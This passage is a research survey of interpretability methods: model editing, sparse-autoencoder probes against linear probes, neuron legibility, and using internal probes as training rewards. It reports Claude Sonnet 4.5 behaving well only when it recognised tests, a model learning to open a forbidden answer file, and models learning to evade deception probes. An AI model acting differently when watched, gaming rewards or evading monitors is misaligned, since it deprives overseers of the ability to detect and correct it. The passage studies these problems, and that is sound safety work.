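Many claims are also too complex to express as one subject with a new object. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studies how deeply models accept false facts, compares AlphaEdit with fine-tuning on many synthetic documents that present a claim in different ways. These documents can include causes, dates and consequences that a single-sentence edit leaves out.

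Fine-tuning has become more competitive since 2022. In Yang and colleagues' single-edit tests, ROME beat FT-M by 69.1% to 56.0% on Llama 3 8B but scored slightly lower on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. After 1,000 edits, FT-M retained between 22.9% and 53.1% of the corrections, depending on the model, while ROME retained 0.1% in all three. But FT-M also destroyed most of the models' answers to unrelated questions, so neither method was a safe way to make 1,000 corrections.

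An engineer can also put the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. This doesn't damage the model's other knowledge, and the fact is easy to remove later. However, it takes up space in every request, and someone has to decide which facts each request needs. Prompting also cannot erase private information from the weights. Meng and colleagues did not compare ROME with prompting. Yang and colleagues left it out too, although they accept that prompting may do better at answering questions.

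Orgad and colleagues count ROME and AlphaEdit among the most concrete and best-validated results of interpretability, but describe targeted repairs in general as "not yet fully practical". The success of single edits supports their praise for these methods if the edits are compared with the fine-tuning methods of 2022. For correcting facts in a working system, the more important comparison is with putting the right answer in the prompt, and ROME has not been shown to work better than that.

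## Sparse autoencoders tested against simpler methods

Model editing starts from a known mistake, such as an outdated fact, but often nobody knows what is wrong with a model. A classifier may score well in tests and then fail in use because it learned an accidental pattern in its training data, and inspecting its weights doesn't reveal that pattern. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked like a good remedy because they rewrite activations as a short list of features that a person can read. Researchers therefore expected SAEs to produce better probes than ordinary methods, but two large tests in 2025 found that they mostly didn't.

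### Why fewer features should generalise better

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish noise, spurious correlations and true signal in what a probe can learn. Noise is a pattern in the particular training examples, and it disappears with enough data. A spurious correlation holds throughout the source of the data but nowhere else. For example, if every harmless request in a collection is a question and every harmful one is a command, a probe can learn to detect question marks. It will pass any test drawn from that collection but miss harmful questions, and training it on more data from the same source will not help.

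An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activation vector. It can add up hundreds of weak hints, including accidental ones. A sparse SAE probe has a small set $S$ of $k$ features to work with:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i a_i\Big).$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $w_i$ is its learned weight, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. If $k$ is 5, the probe uses only the five features most closely tied to the label. Features that respond to violence or weapons should still work on requests from another source. A person can also read the list and remove a feature that responds to question marks.

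The argument assumes that the concept is a simple combination of a few features, and that the SAE has learned those features cleanly.

### SHIFT, the main success

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, gave the idea its best result with a method called SHIFT. They built a deliberately bad training set from short professional biographies, in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier that learned gender would score as well on it as one that learned profession. Most methods for removing such a bias need some labelled counterexamples, such as male nurses, and this set had none. SHIFT has four steps:

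1. The researchers train a linear classifier on a language model's activations and estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to its answers.
2. A person looks at the texts that activate each contributing feature most strongly, and at the words it makes more likely, and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. They retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still switched off.

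The estimate in step 1 avoids a separate patching run for every feature. If $m$ is the classifier's error and $a$ is a feature's strength, the effect of switching the feature off is roughly

$$m(0) - m(a) \approx -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

One backward pass through the network gives the slope $\partial m/\partial a$ for every feature. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate method that averages the slope over ten points between $a$ and zero.

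They found 67 contributing features in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and judged 55 of them irrelevant. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. The table gives percentage accuracy on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

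| Method | Pythia: profession | Gender | Worst | Gemma: profession | Gender | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck, no SAE | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
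| Neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Classifier trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on unbiased data. Removing random features did nothing, so the human choice of features mattered. Marks and colleagues also let a program choose the features using the balanced labels, which the human judges did not use. In Pythia, the program's choices gave the same 88.5% accuracy on profession as the judges' choices. Removing individual neurons worked much worse, because the neurons that carried information about gender also carried information about profession.

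The concept bottleneck is a stronger baseline. It represents each biography only by how closely the model's activations match a list of concept vectors. On Gemma, it performed much better than SHIFT before the retraining step, and SHIFT outperformed it only after that step.

This was also a favourable case for SHIFT. Features that represent gender are easy to recognise, and the people who judged the features had designed the data set, so they knew what to look for. Deleting names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies would be an easier fix, but it was not one of the baselines. Still, the result shows that a person can use SAE features to remove a bias without collecting counterexamples.

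### Detecting harmful requests

In SHIFT, a person decided which features were accidental. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a test of whether a small number of features would generalise better even without that help. The task was to detect harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B, which they chose because they thought SAEs might have an advantage there.

The researchers made the task difficult on purpose. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's refusals. These requests still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The 4,046 training examples used four jailbreaks. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other collections and used two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

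Smith and colleagues scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. With about 20 features, the SAE probes fitted it and did nearly as well on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what had been predicted.

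One possible reason for the gap was that Google DeepMind's SAEs had not been trained on a chat model's own replies. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned the SAEs on conversations containing such replies, which closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data did about as well.

They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered AUC by only 0.002 on familiar examples but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones (0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE). The reconstruction therefore leaves out information that hardly matters on familiar examples but matters more on unfamiliar ones, where the SAE was supposed to help.

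The linear probe performed so well in this experiment that SAEs could not have beaten it by a useful margin. A probe that takes only minutes to train was already good enough. Smith and colleagues recommend linear probes for monitoring deployed models with little compute, and other researchers have since used probes as rewards during training.

### A comparison across 113 data sets

A single task might suit SAEs badly, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

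Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the positive and negative examples. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network.

A researcher who trains probes on dozens of SAEs and reports whichever does best on the test set can easily make SAEs look better than they are, because some probes will beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and only then looked at its test score. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. If SAEs are useful, adding them should raise the average test score.

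With plenty of clean data, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little from that setting, and turned to four harder ones:

- **Scarce data:** as few as two training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** one answer makes up as little as 5% of the examples.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels are randomly flipped.
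- **Covariate shift:** the test inputs differ from the training inputs, for example because they are in another language.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise, although practitioners would have chosen them for up to 40 data sets in some conditions. Validation data are misleading when labels are wrong or inputs have shifted, so for those two settings Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better in both. The evidence is weakest for covariate shift, the setting that matters most to the original argument, because only eight data sets tested it.

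In one of the eight, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best single feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French. The AUC fell because the feature responded more to the English phrase than to its translation in any of 15 other languages, and not at all to the French one, which the label gave no reason to expect.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried an automated method similar to SHIFT. They had a language model rank eight features by relevance, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two of three tasks, keeping only the top feature raised the out-of-distribution AUC, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the original losses. SHIFT can remove accidental features, but it can't repair a relevant feature that fails in French.

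The results conflict with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biological misuse. Bricken's team took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied Bricken's method to 60 data sets, SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. They then gave the baseline the whole prompt too, using a small attention mechanism to choose which tokens to read, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage had therefore come from comparing SAE probes that used the whole prompt with baselines that used only the last token.

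By early 2025, there was little sign that better SAEs would change the result. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones did slightly better under standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Steering and moving between subjects

SAE features can also serve as steering vectors. Steering had a strong record before SAEs became popular. In 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues introduced *Inference-Time Intervention*, which raised the Alpaca model's share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Wang and Veitch later questioned the method's choice of 16 attention heads. SAEs seemed likely to supply thousands of steering vectors without anyone having to collect contrasting examples for each.

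Wu, Arora and colleagues tested that promise in *AxBench* (2025). They asked Gemma 2 models to follow an ordinary instruction while including an unrelated concept, and a language model judged whether the answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive, although the concepts came from the labels of SAE features. SAEs were also worse at detecting concepts than a method that uses the difference between the model's average activations with and without the concept.

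Kantamneni and colleagues also cite an attempt to make a model unlearn knowledge about biological weapons, in which holding the related SAE features at fixed values worked less well than existing methods. SAEs have outperformed other methods in some comparisons, such as one on stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text searches) when labelled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues consider most of these settings niche or contrived, with concepts simple enough for an SAE to capture easily.

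*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors of answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the information given, transfer from one subject to another. A general feature ought to work here, because an unanswerable mathematics problem and an unanswerable question about a news article both lack necessary information. Ordinary probes beat SAE features within the subject used for training, but both transferred inconsistently to other subjects. Because the probes were unreliable across subjects, a better method has more room to improve on them here than in the test on harmful requests. However, the SAE features' labels and their scores on the training subject did not reliably predict which features would transfer.

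### Finding faults in data sets

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues in a way they had not planned. One of the features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the main experiment, which helped the linear probes as much as the SAE probes. Otherwise, the linear probes would presumably have learned to rely on those differences, so the published comparison understates what the SAE contributed.

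Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. In a collection of human and AI-written text, a feature for punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, another feature repeatedly conflicted with the official labels and often seemed to be right. A majority vote of three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong.

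They then showed that logistic regression could expose the same faults. They ran the classifier for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The probe trained on CoLA also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences, but the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the examples with wrong labels.

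In these cases the researchers used an SAE to find the fault, then tried the simpler method when they already knew what to look for. This is weaker evidence than a trial in which two teams search the same data without a hint. An SAE also separates different faults into different features, while a probe mixes them into one direction. This separation is useful for inspecting training data before a model learns from it, and other researchers have since used SAEs for that purpose.

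### Whether the fault lies in the tool

Smith and colleagues list several explanations for their result, with different consequences for future work. One is that the SAE may have missed some of the directions that represent harmful intent, or learned them in a distorted form. If so, better SAEs should help. The losses in reconstruction and the feature that worked only in English support this explanation.

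Another possibility is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts. It may depend on the judgement of whoever labelled the data, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to express it. The near-perfect linear probe is slight evidence against this, because its single direction also worked on unfamiliar data.

The explanation that would most weaken the original argument is that an SAE may represent accidental patterns just as clearly as the true signal. Question marks are a concept too, and limiting a probe to five features does not favor "weapon" over "question mark" if question marks predict the training labels better. A person can judge which features are relevant, as in SHIFT. Smith and colleagues came to doubt that even an ideal SAE would beat linear probes out of distribution, and Kantamneni and colleagues also say that the true features might offer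 only a mild advantage. They suggest testing this on models trained on board games, where researchers know what the true features are.

### The claim that neurons are already legible

Researchers developed SAEs because single neurons were hard to interpret. They blamed this on superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. Some later results made SAEs look less worthwhile. *MIB*, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, tests in part how well researchers can locate the variables a model uses in a calculation. SAE features were no better for this than the ordinary entries of the activation vectors.

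In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the difficulty had been largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the evidence that made superposition famous. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that the two have in common, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

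Cammarata's main explanation for such mixtures is that a neuron starts with one meaning and extends to connected ones. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative values separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Cammarata warns that such percentages depend on what the researcher counts as one job and how weak an activation they include.

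The essay went viral, and several researchers objected. Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of *AxBench*, called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the larger picture. Hilton's objection can hold even if Cammarata is right about the neurons, because the hard part is explaining what thousands of neurons do together, and labeling each one doesn't do that. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much such combinations matter.

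In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Goodfire published in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its specialised feed-forward blocks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Their written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but this was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and put back activations simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

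Those sparsity figures come from one model. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, and across Google's Gemma 3 family that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, because the larger models have so many more. Explaining one prediction of the largest model would therefore mean reading far more neurons.

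Practical comparisons matter more than the share of readable neurons in judging whether SAEs are necessary. Shone and Dunlap (2026) made such comparisons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They chose neurons by reading what activates them and what they add to the output, without labelled examples or a second network to train. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, a weakness SAEs had also shown. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. If the ranking in *AxBench* also holds for these models, a well-written prompt would still steer them better than the neurons do.

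Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, helps explain why a neuron can seem to mix unrelated concepts and still be useful. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

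These findings seem to contradict Marks and colleagues, who tried SHIFT with neurons and gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. However, Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single entry of an activation vector, including the residual stream, whereas Goodfire uses it only for the units inside the feed-forward layers. Marks and colleagues also used older and much smaller models. Repeating SHIFT with feed-forward neurons in a current model would be a good test of Cammarata's claim, because researchers could check whether the resulting classifier ignores gender.

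### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Nanda's cool response to the essay fits the position his team had taken a year earlier. In March 2025, after the test on harmful requests and negative results from other groups, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. That December, Google DeepMind announced that the team would stop aiming for a nearly complete account of how a network works and instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It would measure progress on proxy tasks, practical tests that stand in for the real goal.

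The Google DeepMind team's main example of what to avoid was its own work on SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 improving the balance between accurate reconstruction and few active features. But nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant in practice, so the researchers could not tell from a better score whether SAEs were becoming more useful. The team now believes it learned far more from tests such as the one on harmful requests.

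The new strategy leaves some room for the curiosity that Bau defends. Researchers may explore for a limited time without a task in mind, but should then use a task to check whether their discovery is real.

Google DeepMind recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, linear probes, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing something new only when these fail. It holds up Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but only because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

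## Using a model's internal signals as training rewards

A probe can score a model's answers during training as well as monitor the finished model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each one a number called a reward, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers quickly. Factual accuracy is harder to score because someone has to look up every claim.

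In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used rewards taken from a model's activations to reduce hallucinations (false claims stated as fact) in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards, assumes that the activations contain information about truth that the model's answers do not reflect. Goodfire's article about the work, also titled *Features as Rewards*, suggests that this may be because earlier training rewarded confident answers, or because the network checks facts in a place that has little influence on what it writes.

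### How the probes supply a reward

To get labelled examples, Prasad and colleagues first had Gemma write long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as biography, law and medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 5 million checkable claims and looked them up on the web. It found support for 65.5% of them, marked 22.9% as unsupported and could not settle the rest. Gemma then had to maintain, retract or correct each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the retractions and corrections. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error, but 69.4% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

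The researchers used these labels to train four probes on the original Gemma's activations:

- The localisation probe marks where each claim begins and ends.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error.
- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the specific error.

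The classification probe had an AUC of 0.94, and the two that judge Gemma's responses had 0.88. All four probes use attention to combine information from many tokens, which makes them more complex than linear probes.

Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The model in training writes answers to a batch of questions.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answers, and the first two probes flag claims that are at least 70% likely to be false.
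3. The model makes 32 attempts to deal with each flagged claim.
4. The frozen copy reads the attempts, and the correction or retraction probe scores them. The frozen copy also judges in words whether each attempt is readable and specific. Attempts that fail get a reward of zero or less.
5. Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for that claim, and less likely if it is below.

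In one answer, the model called Babe Ruth a "12-time World Series champion" and said he won some of those titles as a coach. After the probes flagged this, the trained model correctly added that Ruth won seven titles, all as a player. If such a correction scored 0.9 during training and the 32 attempts averaged 0.4, the difference of 0.5 would make the model more likely to produce it. Prasad and colleagues chose this example by hand. They also show a failed correction that the probe scored at 0.785, so the reward is sometimes badly wrong.

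Retractions are easier to learn than corrections, so the researchers capped the reward for a retraction at 0.65, while a correction can receive up to 0.95. Maintaining a claim receives no reward.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The headline 58% fall in hallucinations comes from the trained model and the monitor working together. After training, the first two probes keep running while the model writes. When they flag a claim, the model inserts a correction or retraction into its answer and continues. In the best version, the model makes 32 attempts, and the probes select the highest-scoring attempt of the most common type.

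On 999 test questions, the original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer. The trained model made 15.8 without any inserted corrections, a reduction of 10%. Inserting corrections lowered the number to 9.6, a further reduction of 35 percentage points relative to the original model, because the text after a correction contained fewer new errors. The insertions also resolved 3.1 of the remaining false claims per answer, but they wrongly corrected or withdrew 0.9 true ones. Counting those as errors leaves 7.4 per answer, a further reduction of 13 points.

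| Set-up | Trained model alone | Fewer errors after insertions | Errors resolved | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with monitor and insertions | 0% | 25.9% | 5.0% | 30.9% |
| Trained model, responses kept out of the answer | 10.0% | 0% | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| Trained model with insertions | 10.0% | 34.7% | 11.8% | 56.6% |
| Trained model with insertions, best of 32 attempts | 10.0% | 35.4% | 12.5% | 58.0% |

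The original model with the monitor achieved more than half of the headline reduction. Training added about 26 points, and choosing among 32 attempts added only 1.4. Without the monitor, the trained model achieves only the 10% improvement.

When the trained model inserted its corrections, 85% of the monitor's flags were right, but the monitor caught only 56% of the false claims. The model fixed 22% of the errors that the monitor caught, correctly retracted 36%, and failed to deal with the other 42%.

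Training also made the model almost always give up true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged. It kept them in about 0.1% of cases or fewer, compared with 29% to 44% before training. The reward rules probably caused this, since keeping a claim was never rewarded. The model therefore learned to write better corrections but not to judge whether a correction was needed, so any increase in false alarms would directly make its answers worse.

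In about 3% of answers, a mistaken insertion derailed the rest of the answer. For example, when asked about the real court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

Other abilities changed little. The score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and nine other benchmarks changed by one point or less. When Gemini compared pairs of answers from the two models, without insertions, it preferred the trained model's in 50.9% of cases. The trained model made almost the same number of claims as before without insertions and 7% fewer with them, so vaguer answers explain only a small part of the fall in errors.

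Gemini labelled the training data and measured the final result. If it labels certain true claims as false, the probes will learn the same error, and the test will count that error as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 of Gemini's labels and grades by hand but do not give an error rate.

### Cost and the missing baselines

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini would have cost 90 times as much, counting only its fee of $35 per thousand web searches:

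$$32{,}768 \text{ attempts} \times 300 \text{ steps} \times \$0.035 = \$344{,}064.$$

This comparison leaves out the cost of building the probes. Gemini checked the 5 million claims twice, in groups of ten, and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At one search fee per request, that labelling would cost about $58,000. Including this reduces the cost advantage from 90 times to between five and six times for a single training run, though later runs could reuse the probes. More accurate rewards from Gemini might also have achieved the same result in fewer training steps.

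A still cheaper alternative is to have Gemma grade its own corrections in writing. Prasad and colleagues tested this on the untrained model by choosing the best of many attempts. A single attempt dealt with about 17% of the detected errors. Choosing among 256 attempts raised this to 34% when the probes picked the best one, but only to 22% when Gemma's grades did. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of a correction that its written grades did not. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own grades made the model hallucinate more, but the researchers did not repeat that expensive experiment with the final method.

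The other baselines are weak. An early attempt at ordinary fine-tuning on the correction data raised the share of fixed errors by only 2 to 4 points, and the team dropped it, partly because of the cost of scaling it up. The team also did not compare the probes with a standard reward model trained on the same labels. Such a model is usually a language model with a scoring layer on top (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*). A frozen Gemma with a probe attached is similar, except that standard reward training also adjusts the language model. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from reading Gemma's existing activations and how much from having over 600,000 graded examples.

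### When a good predictor makes a bad target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Suppose a probe's score is $s = u + e$, where $u$ is the true quality of an answer and $e$ is the probe's error. If both follow independent normal distributions, measured from their averages, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid s] = \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{\text{Var}(u)+\text{Var}(e)}\,s.$$

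If quality and scoring error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Choosing the highest-scoring answer still helps, but quality improves less than the score does. Training on the score can do worse because it changes which answers the model produces. If error is easier to increase than quality, the score can keep rising while quality falls.

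*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a simulated experiment with Octo-Base, a network that controls a robot by generating short sequences of movements. Some features of an SAE trained on the network's activations tracked the stage of the task and, in a small pilot, were associated with success. The experimenters generated several candidate sequences and chose the one that scored highest on these features. This gave much higher scores than choosing at random, but the robot completed its task in only one of four trials, the same as when sequences were chosen at random or by random features. With the network's normal procedure, it succeeded in all four.

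Four trials are too few to estimate a success rate. Since random choice did equally badly, the result suggests that the features gave no useful guidance, not that they made the robot worse. The lack of training in this experiment cannot explain why it failed where Gemma succeeded, because Gemma's probes also improved results when they only chose among an untrained model's attempts.

The source of the signal is a more likely explanation. Prasad and colleagues trained their reward probes on hundreds of thousands of grades for the same kind of correction the probes would later score. The robot's SAE learned its features without labels, and a feature can respond to the stage of a task without measuring which movement is best. The robot's movements also change its later situation, so a sequence may score well and still leave the arm badly placed. Gemma's corrections, by contrast, could be judged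 largely from the text. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

A probe trained on good labels can still be a poor reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford University student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles with exactly checkable answers. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted whether its answers were correct with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when the probe supplied the reward for further training, accuracy fell by 25 points because the model learned stylistic habits that the probe associated with correct answers.

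Multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact check prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer then received almost no reward, however high its probe score. Prasad and colleagues' checks for readability and specificity work similarly, though they do not test whether a correction is true. The researchers also penalised the model for moving too far from a recent version of itself.

### Goodfire's plan and the objection to it

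Goodfire presents the hallucination result as an early demonstration of a larger programme it calls intentional design. In his essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist Thomas McGrath describes current training as guess and check. He wants to use interpretability to see what a model would learn from each example and keep only the intended part. For example, a model trained on mathematics written in pirate speech should learn the mathematics without the pirate speech. Developers can also control what a model learns by changing the training data, but this approach changes the training signal.

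Goodfire has a commercial interest in this programme. It published the essay on 5 February 2026, the same day it announced a new round of funding. Its article on the hallucination result also advertises Silico, a platform that customers can use to inspect and change models.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) notes that opponents call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". If developers penalise a model whenever a deception probe fires, the model may become honest, or it may keep deceiving in a way the probe cannot detect. In the second case, the developers would lose their monitor while believing they had solved the problem. Critics also value the guess-and-check loop that McGrath wants to replace, because a model's activations are more trustworthy evidence about it when training has not optimised them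 to look good.

McGrath accepts that simple versions of the technique fail in this way. He argues that developers should not work against backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change each weight. If the data reinforce a concept and a developer blocks one direction that represents it, the model will learn to represent it in another. He also suggests using interpretability tools that need little compute for training and different, more thorough ones for testing. But he acknowledges that many current tools share the same assumptions, so a change that makes one fail might make others fail too, and that all the proposed solutions are still hypothetical. Nanda also argued in February 2026 that it was reasonable to research this kind of training.

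The frozen copy is Goodfire's main protection so far. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Goodfire's follow-up, give the mathematical reason. If the model writes text $\tau$ with probability $\pi_\theta(\tau)$, and a probe gives it the score $s$, the average score changes with the weights $\theta$ in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}\big[s\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s\big].$$

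The first term changes which texts the model writes. The second changes the activations that a given text produces, so the model can improve its score without changing what it writes. If the probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the model, a given text always gets the same score, and the second term is zero. The model can still learn to write text that misleads the probe.

### Whether probes still work after training

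Prasad and colleagues tested whether their reward probes could still choose good corrections after training. The chosen responses dealt with about 55.5% of detected errors when the probes read the frozen copy's activations, and 55.3% when they read the trained model's own. The monitor also caught almost the same share of false claims before and after training, about 62% and 61% when corrections were kept out of the text.

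This was a fairly mild test of the objection, because training rewarded good corrections but never penalised the model for triggering the monitor, which put little pressure on the model to evade it. Prasad and colleagues also accept that longer training might change the result. The reward probes' stability is still encouraging, although reinforcement learning may barely move such directions when training puts no pressure on them. In a study of cheating on programming problems, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that three concept directions were almost unchanged after ordinary reinforcement learning (cosine similarity of at least 0.99).

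Libon and colleagues tested the riskier method, in which training changes the activations directly through the probe. They used two models that readily answered harmful requests. When the probe stayed fixed, the models soon satisfied it completely but remained harmful. When the researchers kept updating the probe to follow the changing activations, harmfulness fell substantially, and newly trained linear probes still detected harmfulness about as well as before. A similar procedure raised another model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

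Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the less harmful models' responses to harmful requests, and many responses were broken text. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The probe penalised harmful content without specifying what a good answer should look like.

Fel and colleagues compared training through the probe with using the probe only as a reward. One experiment rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for solving number puzzles whose answers were in a file it was told not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100%. The other experiment used Libon and colleagues' harmfulness task. The table shows how well the original probe worked after training, measured by accuracy averaged over the two classes for the puzzles and by AUC for harmfulness.

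| Task | Before training | After training through the probe | After using the probe only as a reward | New probe after training through the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
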